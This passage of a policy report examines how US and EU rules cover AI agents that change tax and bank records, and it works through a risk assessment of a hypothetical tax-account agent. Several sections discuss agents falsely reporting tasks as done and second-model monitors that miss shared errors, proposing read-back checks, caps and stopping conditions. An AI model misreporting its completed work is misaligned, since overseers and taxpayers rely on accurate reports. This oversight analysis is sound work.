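1. The purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process.
2. The quality of the data and whether it suits the purpose.
3. The possible effects on the public's privacy and rights, both of using the AI and of not using it.
4. When and how the agency will reassess the system.
5. Costs and expected savings.
6. Comments from a reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the system.
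7. The signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The comparison with the existing process can favour an agent. If clerks get 2% of adjustments wrong and take four months to reach a taxpayer's letter, an agent that gets 1% wrong may be an improvement, and keeping the current process also harms people.

The signature makes one official answerable for the risk, whereas HMRC's Child Benefit checks had no such official. An agency must also reassess a high-impact use if it changes the AI, or how it uses the AI, so much that earlier tests become misleading. OMB calls such a change a significant modification.

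Giving an agent its first write tool should prompt a new assessment, even if the model is unchanged, because the earlier assessment covered an agent that could only read. OMB doesn't grade agents by what they are allowed to change, so an office has to recognise for itself that moving up an authority level calls for reassessment.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Agencies had 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document that they followed the practices. Since April 2026, they have had to safely stop using any high-impact AI function that doesn't comply, unless an exception applies.

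Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. When possible, people must be able to choose whether to take part. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, which matters for an agent that can post 3,000 adjustments a day. In the earlier example, errors that went undetected for 30 days left 900 accounts wrong, and a 30-day pilot would be short for most government software.

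The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing, based on that system's risks, that following the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify each year that it is still valid. The agency publishes a summary of the waiver.

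Stopping an agent may be hard in practice. The memo covers only the AI function, so a tax office could switch off its agent and keep the ledger running. But if the agent has replaced most of the 75 clerks needed to post the same adjustments, someone will still have to post them. An office that wants to be able to stop its agent has to keep enough trained staff or plan for the backlog in advance.

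The memo creates no rights for the public. A taxpayer who discovers that the IRS never assessed the agent that changed her account would have to challenge the entry under some other law.

### What auditors found at the IRS

In a September 2026 report, TIGTA examined five high-impact AI uses that were already helping the IRS select cases with data from its Compliance Data Warehouse. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21.

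TIGTA found records of data-quality testing for only one of the five. Managers and data scientists told the auditors that their teams had checked the data and judged it suitable. They may well have, but without records nobody can tell what they checked or repeat the checks after the data changes. The unit in charge hadn't made standard written procedures a priority, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

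Late policy and guidance partly caused the delay. The IRS adopted its policy to meet the memo's requirements in February 2026, only two months before the deadline, and the same unit said in July that it was still waiting for implementation guidance from the Treasury.

The IRS agreed with both of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had introduced standard data-quality procedures on 13 July and would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Neither the IRS nor TIGTA appears to have announced whether the IRS completed the assessments by then. Neither news report mentions the IRS suspending those uses or waiving the requirements. If it did neither, it continued them after M-25-21 required it to stop.

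The missing documents show that a deadline and a duty to stop were not enough to make one of the largest federal agencies finish its assessments on time, but they don't prove that the tools harmed anyone. Five tools are also too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, and neither report describes any of them as an AI agent.

Staff losses may make the next deadline harder to meet. In its March 2026 report, GAO found that the IRS's research and analytics group, which also compiles the agency's AI inventory, had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time. The IRS still planned to use more AI, but it hadn't worked out which skills it lacked or how to replace them. The Washington Times (2026) reported that some employees left at such short notice that the agency didn't always know whether a project was active, paused or cancelled. FedScoop reported that one official told GAO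 the IRS might shelve a model that flags returns for audit because there might be no one left to do the audits.

GAO also found that more than a quarter of the entries in the AI inventory lacked an explanation of how the tool would benefit the agency. An impact assessment starts with the expected benefit, so the staff responsible for those tools may struggle to write even the first item. Tools missing from the inventory are even less likely to get an assessment.

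The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, but agreement is a weak sign that it will carry them out soon. By December 2025, the IRS had implemented two of the 16 recommendations GAO made in three earlier reports that covered the agency's AI.

### Banks and the model-risk guidance

M-25-21 doesn't apply to private banks. Since 2011, American regulators had relied on guidance called SR 11-7 for the statistical models that banks use, for example to estimate whether a borrower will repay. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

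The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice, in which a bank generally validates a model before first using it, compares its outputs with what later happened, and monitors it for declining performance. Experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes should challenge the model's design. Banks should also consider what several models have in common, because one faulty data source can distort them all.

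Much of this would suit an agent, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also defines a model in a way that fits agents poorly, as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as a 4% chance of default. An agent that refunds a card charge may never produce an estimate. Banks should still use their general risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

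The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and regulators expect it to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act against a bank if poor model management leads it to break the law or behave unsafely.

In June, regulators were asking banks about human oversight and "kill switches" for agents during routine examinations, while relying on existing rules, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, regulators wanted to know what limits banks put on agents, whether banks could track and audit agents' decisions, and how they would shut an agent down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both are Reuters reports that rely on unnamed sources.

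### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence*, published on 4 November 2026, sets out a framework on agents. The title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI, following an executive order that autumn. The framework gives bank examiners 16 topics to consider, including permitted uses, human oversight, auditability and recovery.

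The main principle of the OCC's AI framework is that controls should become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. In the OCC's example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may weigh how reversible an action is, how much the system does on its own, how sensitive its data is and whether anyone can trace its outputs, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The framework uses these factors to sort AI applications into four illustrative tiers. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, and agents that contact customers on their own initiative are in the second.

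A bank may write down what each agent may and may not do, specifically enough to test. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives the law firm's own example of a customer-service agent that can answer questions about an account but can't waive fees or issue refunds. The OCC adds that a bank may treat anything outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable, which helps address the problem of corrupt success.

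Examiners may consider whether the people overseeing an agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The Citibank employees who approved the Revlon payment had the authority to stop it but misunderstood what the payment program would do.

The framework may also require a bank to keep records good enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and to have procedures for suspending the agent and reversing harmful changes, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

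All of this is optional, because the OCC mostly writes that a bank "may" or "could" do something, creates no new requirements, and tells examiners that banks needn't assess themselves against the document. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, since their examiners have it. The FDIC is worried that examiners may discourage useful experiments. It has asked for comments on how to distinguish unsafe adoption from a well-controlled trial, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

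### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not AI that detects financial fraud.

The list does not include tax administration. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that AI for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement. An agent that cuts off a family's benefit would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that adds the same amount to the family's tax bill probably would not.

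The Act also exempts some AI that only prepares material for a decision, unless it profiles people. An agent that assembles a benefit file might be exempt, even if the official deciding the claim reads little else.

For high-risk uses, the system must keep automatic logs, and staff must be able to override or stop it. Public bodies, and banks that use AI to assess people's credit, must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

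### How the rules treat four risks of agents

The table compares how the rules address the risks described in earlier sections. The OCC column draws on law firms' summaries of its framework.

| | M-25-21 | Bank model-risk guidance | OCC framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers agents | Yes, in high-impact uses | No | Yes, without binding rules | Yes, in high-risk uses |
| Spread of errors | Only through general duties to study effects and monitor | Faults that several models share | Finding everyone affected after a mistake | Feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
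| False reports of completed work | Not by name | Not by name | Not by name | Not by name |
| Audit trail | Traceability "where possible" | Records about the model, not about each change | Records that can reconstruct significant actions | Automatic logs, which users keep for at least six months |
| Reversal | Appeals, and a fail-safe when practicable | Not covered | A factor in the risk rating, plus procedures for reversing harm | Staff must be able to override or reverse an output |

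The clearest gap is false reports of completed work. The OCC framework mentions independent verification of completion, but Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes it as part of compensating customers after an AI error. It checks whether the bank finished remedying the error, not whether an agent completed each task it reported as done. OMB comes close to covering this when it warns that AI can create risk by silently declining to take an action, but none of its seven practices specifically requires an agency to look for this.

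An appeal is also a limited way to reverse an error, because it helps only a taxpayer who knows about the wrong entry, and it doesn't correct copies of that entry held elsewhere.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

The argument for leaving the rules unchanged is that they already apply to agents. M-25-21 covers AI that acts with or without human oversight, and its definition of high-impact AI refers to "decisions or actions". An agency that tested an agent properly, monitored it and studied its effects would probably find false reports and spreading errors even if no rule named them. General duties also stay relevant longer than detailed ones, which could be out of date by the time an agency had trained its staff to follow them.

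For banks, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* similarly argues that regulators left agents out of the guidance because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks must still meet existing expectations on risk and the other rules on how they use AI's output. The experience of the IRS also supports this side. Its immediate problem was that it hadn't done the assessments the current rules require, and adding more requirements might only have increased the number it failed to meet.

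The opposing argument is that these rules suit models that advise people better than agents that change records. A credit score has no effect until someone uses it, so it makes sense to check whether the score is accurate and whether that person can overrule it. Once an agent has posted an entry, it is more urgent to check whether the entry matches the request, what else has used it and whether anyone can reverse it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that banks are left to work out how to handle agents. The OCC evidently saw some need for more, since it published a separate framework less than seven months after the guidance that excluded agents.

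The second argument is stronger on content. An agency could complete all seven parts of OMB's impact assessment for an agent with a write tool and never find out how often the agent falsely reports success or how long a wrong entry would take to reverse. The first argument is correct that the general duties leave room for these questions, but an overworked office is unlikely to add them unprompted.

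An agency wouldn't need a new law to assess these four risks. OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices, and the risks fit under existing headings. The rate of false reports belongs with the test results, the spread and reversal of errors with the effects on the public, and the audit trail with the monitoring plan. If the agency can't yet assess one of these risks, the official who has to sign off on the risk has a good reason to limit the agent to drafting.

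## A worked risk assessment of an agent that corrects tax accounts

Suppose a tax agency wants an AI agent to correct addresses and refund holds, and an official must decide how much it may do on its own. The agency and agent are invented, and every figure about them is an assumption. Figures about real taxpayers, clerks and language models come from published sources.

Refund holds, which stop a payment while the agency checks a return, are common. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026) reported that the IRS suspended more than 14 million individual returns during the 2026 filing season. More than a million people got their refunds later than normal, after waiting about 5.5 weeks on average.

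### What the agent can change

The agent handles 20,000 cases a week and makes one main write in each. It changes an address in 12,500 cases, releases a hold in 5,000 and extends a hold in 2,500. It also saves a note in every case file. It has no tool for changing a balance or a bank account.

| Failure | Who bears the harm | How the agency could detect it | What reversal can do |
|---|---|---|---|
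| Posts a wrong address | The taxpayer, whose letters go to a stranger | Write to both the old and new addresses, and track returned mail | Restores the address, but not a missed deadline |
| Releases a thief's refund | The public, and the person whose identity the thief used | Compare the return with employers' wage statements | Rarely recovers the money |
| Extends a hold on an honest return | A taxpayer who may need the money for rent | Give every hold an end date, and sample extended holds | Pays the refund, but can't give back the weeks |
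| Reports a change it never made | A taxpayer who thinks the problem is over | Read-back check | Makes the change late |
| Saves a wrong note | Whoever the next decision affects | Compare a sample of notes with the original letters | Corrects the note, but not decisions that relied on it |

Relying on taxpayers to report these failures would be slow. During the 2026 filing season, people whose returns the IRS had stopped on suspicion of identity theft made 2.4 million calls to the phone line for getting their refunds released. Employees answered 19% of those calls. If each call had an independent 19% chance of being answered, about 35% of callers would not have reached anyone after five attempts.

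A wrong address can cause a taxpayer to miss a court deadline. Taxpayers have 90 days to ask the Tax Court to review a notice of deficiency, the formal letter proposing more tax. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Fiscal Year 2027 Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) describes a bill, which had passed the House, that would let judges excuse a late petition for good cause. A taxpayer may be able to argue that a notice sent to the wrong address doesn't count, but only after she learns that it exists.

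If the agent releases a refund to a thief, the real taxpayer has to wait for an identity-theft case to be resolved. These cases take an average of 600 days to close, according to the same report.

### The expected weekly loss

The formula adds the cost of wrong writes that nobody catches to the cost of false successes that nobody catches:

weekly loss = N[p(1−d)(r·c₁ + (1−r)c₂) + q(1−e)c₃]

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
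|---|---|---|
| N | Cases a week | 20,000 |
| p | Share of cases in which the agent posts a wrong entry | 1% |
| d | Share of wrong entries that a person or program catches before they do harm | 60% |
| r | Share of the uncaught wrong entries that the agency can still reverse when it finds them | 75% |
| c₁ | Cost of a wrong entry that the agency can reverse | $50 |
| c₂ | Cost of a wrong entry that it can't reverse | $2,000 |
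| q | Share of cases in which the agent falsely reports success | 0.5% |
| e | Share of false successes that the read-back check catches | 0 or 95% |
| c₃ | Cost of a false success that nobody catches | $150 |

The costs include losses to taxpayers as well as to the agency. Otherwise, a refund that arrives six months late would look almost free.

Each week the agent posts 200 wrong entries, and reviewers and programs catch 120. Of the other 80, the agency can reverse 60 for $3,000 in total, while the remaining 20 cost $40,000. The agent also sends 100 false reports of success. Without a read-back check, these cost $15,000 and bring the weekly loss to $58,000. A check that catches 95% of the false reports leaves five, which cost $750, and reduces the weekly loss to $43,750.

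The check is therefore worth running if it costs less than $14,250 a week. It could be worth much more, because the assumed 0.5% is well below the rates in published agent tests. It may also catch some wrong entries, such as an address that doesn't match the approved request. The agency should count those under d.

### Which input matters most

Starting from $43,750, with the read-back check in place, this is what happens when the agency halves one source of loss at a time.

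| Change | Weekly loss |
|---|---|
| Wrong entries fall from 1% to 0.5% | $22,250 |
| Share of wrong entries caught rises from 60% to 80% | $22,250 |
| Cost of an irreversible error falls from $2,000 to $1,000 | $23,750 |
| Irreversible share falls from 25% to 12.5% | $24,250 |
| Cost of a reversible error falls from $50 to $25 | $42,250 |
| False successes fall from 0.5% to 0.25% | $43,375 |

Four of the inputs matter about equally on this test, but an agency could know some of them much better than others. A few thousand checked cases would be enough to estimate the error rate fairly well, but an irreversible error might cost $500 or $10,000, depending on who suffers it and what follows. Across that range, the weekly loss runs from $13,750 to $203,750. This cost is therefore the input that matters most, and the $2,000 assumed here may be too low, because the average refund in 2026 was $3,275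 and a thief who gets one usually keeps all of it.

The agency can't set this cost, but it can choose which writes the agent makes. The next table splits the 80 uncaught errors by type of write. The split is another assumption, chosen to add up to the same totals.

| Write | Uncaught errors a week | Irreversible ones | Weekly loss | Loss per uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an address | 50 | 4 | $10,300 | $206 |
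| Release a hold | 20 | 12 | $24,400 | $1,220 |
| Extend a hold | 10 | 4 | $8,300 | $830 |

Releases account for a quarter of the cases and more than half of the loss from wrong writes, although the agent is equally accurate on all three types. One authority level for the whole agent would be too strict for most address changes or too loose for releases.

### Errors that arrive together

The formula gives an average, and very different weekly totals can produce the same average. If each case independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the agent makes about 200 wrong writes a week, with a standard deviation of about 14. Nearly every week would have between 160 and 240 wrong writes, and the agency could staff for that.

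Now suppose the agent normally makes no mistakes, but each week there is a 1% chance that something, perhaps a redesigned form, makes it get every case wrong. The average is still 200 errors a week, but the standard deviation is about 1,990, because 99 weeks in 100 have no errors and the other has 20,000.

If reviewers still caught 60% of the errors in that week, the loss would be $4.3 million, nearly twice the formula's estimate for a whole year. They might catch far fewer, since a fault that affects every case may look normal to every reviewer. A twelve-week trial could easily miss the problem too, because there is an 89% chance that it would include no bad week.

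Real agents presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the middle ground with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always occur together. The standard deviation is then:

√(Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ])

With 20,000 cases a week, a correlation of only 0.01 between any two cases raises the standard deviation of weekly failures from 14 to about 200. Even a slight tendency for cases to fail together therefore adds more variation than independent failures do.

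### Whether a second model would catch the errors

A second language model could work each case separately, with any disagreement going to an employee, but this check would miss cases where both models made the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. When the researchers used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

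Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation directly. They gave models a choice between one true and one false answer, and found an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They converted these figures into an effective number of independent agents:

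effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Ten copies of the same agent are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, while ten agents from different model families would be equivalent to about 2.2. Increasing the number of copies from five to 40 made almost no difference.

If those correlations held for tax cases, and both models had a 1% error rate, a second copy of the agent's own model would catch about 32% of its errors. A different model would catch about 60%, which matches the value assumed for d. A model whose errors were fully independent of the agent's would catch 99%.

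The correlations may well differ for tax cases. Begin and colleagues used small models and questions built around common misconceptions, which could make shared errors more likely. But Kim and colleagues found that better models share more of their errors, so today's strongest models might share even more. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports something similar from simulated financial markets, where capable models from different companies behaved more alike than weak models from the same company. It found that sharing a provider didn't predict the correlation, while Kim and colleagues found a modest effect. Neither result suggests that buying the second model from a different provider is enough.

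Comparing the structure of the text that models write may be a better way to choose the second model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed ordinary text from 38 models to measure how much structure each pair had in common, after allowing for the mix of characters they used. They then tested the models on questions from ten unrelated tests. Pairs whose writing was least alike shared about half as much error beyond chance as pairs whose writing was most alike. Similarity of meaning, a more obvious measure, showed almost no such difference. But the study covers question answering rather than agents with tools, and it doesn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a system safer.

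Ordinary software is a safer source of independent checks. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for managing investments with many agents, recommends mixing models with programs whose results don't depend on a language model. For this agency, a program could check that a new address exists and matches the one on the employer's latest wage statement. It would still miss an address that the employer got wrong, but because it doesn't read the taxpayer's letter, it can't misread it the way two models might.

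### Why multiplying rankings can mislead

Many organisations would assess this agent with a failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering. Staff score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

The ranks show that a failure with frequency 8 happens more often than one with frequency 2, but not whether it happens four times as often or 400 times. Quality Digest points out that multiplying such ranks is invalid, and *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". The table shows how the method could go wrong here, again with assumed figures.

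| | Untidy case note | Refund released to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × frequency × detection | 2 × 8 × 5 = 80 | 9 × 2 × 4 = 72 |
| Cases a week | 400 | 10 |
| Missed by checks | 200 | 4 |
| Cost of each missed case | $5 | $3,275 |
| Weekly loss | $1,000 | $13,100 |

The agency would fix the notes first, although the refunds cost 13 times as much. The score also leaves out reversibility, so a wrong payment that the agency can still stop gets the same score as one it can never recover.

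Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator* explains that a handbook from two car-industry bodies has replaced the product of the three ranks with a table. Staff look up the ranks together, so a low frequency can't cancel out a high severity. Listing and ranking failures is still a good way to start, particularly before anyone has data. The loss formula also multiplies its inputs, but these are counts, shares and dollars, which the agency can later check against what happened.

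### What the dollar figure leaves out

A $2,000 loss that only annoys one family can lead to another's eviction. The National Taxpayer Advocate's 2026 report to Congress found that the people whose returns fall outside automated processing often have the fewest resources, and that those most affected by delays are often the least able to absorb them. The agent would deal with these same people, because returns that go through without trouble don't need correcting.

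An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 1,000 of the week's 20,000 cases involve letters in Spanish, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong and 0.8% of the rest. The overall rate is still about 1%, but the Spanish-language cases are 5% of the total and account for a quarter of the errors. The agency should measure the rate separately by language, paper letters, disability and anything else that might make a case harder for the agent to read.

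Some agencies would account for hardship by raising c₂ for poorer households. That is reasonable, but many small savings could still outweigh one family's lost home. The agency can avoid this by setting a separate limit, for example that no wrong hold lasts more than two weeks, whatever the weekly loss.

Loss of trust is harder to put into the formula. If people learn that the agency's letters are sometimes wrong, some will ignore correct ones, and the agency will have more debts to chase. Twenty thousand errors in one week would probably damage trust more than the same number spread over two years, because they would be in the news. No reliable monetary estimate of this damage is available, so the assessment should describe it in words and leave it out of the total.

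### What clerks get wrong

The agency can't judge the agent's 1% error rate without knowing its clerks' error rate. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* pooled 84 papers on how often medical data contain errors. The error rate was 0.29% of fields when one person typed in the data, and 0.14% when two people typed in the same data and someone resolved the differences. It was 6.57% when people picked out the relevant facts from medical records.

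These error rates are per field, while the agent's is per case. An address has about five fields. At 0.29% per field, a clerk would get something wrong in about 1.4% of addresses, and double entry would cut this to 0.7%. With the other assumptions unchanged, 20,000 cases a week would produce $60,200 in losses from wrong writes under single entry and $30,100 under double entry, compared with $43,000 for the agent.

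A decision about a hold is more like picking facts out of a medical record, so both clerks and the agent may do much worse at it than at typing. But clinical data differ from tax letters, and many of the errors in those papers may have been harmless. The agency should give the same few hundred cases to its clerks and the agent, without telling the people who mark the answers which ones came from the agent.

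The comparison also leaves out correlated errors, which are less likely among the hundred clerks this work would need.

### What the backlog costs

Keeping the agent out of the records also has drawbacks, and the official should sign for those too. TIGTA (2026) found in a January memo that the IRS's main inventories of unprocessed work were 129% higher in December 2025 than before the pandemic. One category of amended returns had grown from 132,831 to 548,736. During the filing season, total inventories rose from 1.9 million to 2.4 million by the end of February 2026, when more than 72% of amended returns had waited longer than the agency's target, according to FedScoop's *IRS inventories rose in 2026 following staff cuts, programming delay*.

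An agent couldn't have cleared all of that. Paper returns piled up partly because the IRS didn't finish the programming for them until mid-February. Individuals waited five months on average for their amended returns in 2025, though that may have improved since. According to Bloomberg Law's *IRS Closes Thousands of Amended Returns, Reducing Huge Backlog* (2026), an IRS official said in May that the backlog of individuals' amended returns was in "pretty good shape", and the agency had closed about 200,000 of them during the season.

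We can roughly estimate the cost of delay by assuming that the agent brings each release forward by four weeks, and that a taxpayer waiting for her refund has to borrow the average refund of $3,275 at 7% a year. Four weeks of interest would cost her about $18. At 5,000 releases a week, the agent would save taxpayers about $88,000 a week, more than three times the expected loss from wrong releases.

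On average, not using the agent at all would probably cost more than using it. But thousands of people would each gain $18 while about a dozen errors would each cost $2,000 or more, and some of the faster refunds would go to thieves. As a middle option, the agent could draft the releases and employees could post them from the original pages, which may give taxpayers much of the time saving with fewer losses.

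### Authority levels and volume caps

These figures support using the agent, but with a different authority level for each type of write. They also support limiting how much it can do before a shared fault comes to light. A simple way to set a cap is:

cap = loss the agency can bear ÷ cost of one uncaught wrong write

This assessment assumes the worst case, in which every write is wrong and nobody catches the errors. It also assumes that the agency can bear a loss of $250,000 for each type of write and would take a week to notice a shared fault.

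| Write | Authority level | Starting cap a week |
|---|---|---|
| Change an address that a program has matched to a second source | Write alone | 1,200 for all address changes |
| Change any other address | Write after approval | Included in the 1,200 |
| Release a hold | Write after approval | 200 |
| Extend a hold | Draft for a person | 300 |
| Save a case note | Write alone, in a field marked "inferred" | One for each case |

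If all three main types failed in the same week, the loss would be about $740,000. Matched address changes would move down a level under the IRS's current rule that a person must review AI output.

Extending a hold has the smallest expected loss of the three actions, but it gets the lowest level because nobody sees money leave and the taxpayer who could object may not get through on the phone. An employee should have to give a reason each time the agency extends a hold.

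The agency can raise the caps by finding faults sooner. If it checks a sample of address changes every day, it can allow about 1,200 a day instead of 1,200 a week. For releases, holding payments for a few days would help more, because a wrong release that a check finds in that time costs about $50. At that cost, the same $250,000 covers all 5,000 releases. Until the agency checks releases before payment, employees can post those above the cap from the agent's drafts.

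### The trial and its stopping conditions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that a more capable agent isn't automatically more reliable, so consistency, awareness of likely failure and the worst possible harm need tests of their own. The trial could include them as follows:

1. On a copy of the ledger, the agent works 300 closed cases five times each. Staff know the right outcomes, so they can see both how often it is wrong and how often it gives different answers to the same letter.
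2. For four weeks it drafts live cases. Clerks work a random share of the same cases without seeing the drafts.
3. It then writes under the starting caps. A program compares every report with the system of record, and employees check 4,200 randomly chosen cases against the original documents. At ten minutes each this takes 700 hours, and it measures a 1% error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.
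4. The agency replaces the assumed values with the measured ones and recalculates the loss for each type of write. If the loss is acceptable, it doubles the caps, up to the limits that its detection time allows, and waits four weeks before it doubles them again.

The agency should write down the stopping conditions before the trial begins, when nobody has yet promised a minister a smaller backlog. Software should block further writes if any of these happens:

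- The agent changes an account that no request covers, even once.
- The read-back check stops running, or finds false successes in more than 1% of a day's cases.
- Employees find 12 or more wrong writes in a week's random sample of 500. If the true rate were 1%, chance alone would produce this about one week in 200.
- Three wrong writes in a week share a cause, such as the same form or the same misread code.
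- The supplier changes the model, or the agency changes the agent's tools or instructions. The agent then goes back to the closed cases.

When the software blocks the agent's writes, clerks should take over the urgent cases, starting with refunds for people in hardship. The agency should practise this handover once during the trial. The official who signed for the risk should decide when the agent restarts, not the team that runs it.

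Even 24 weeks without a serious fault would leave much doubt. If each week had a 1% chance of being disastrous, there would still be a 79% chance of no disastrous week in 24. The agency should therefore keep a cap on releases after the trial ends.
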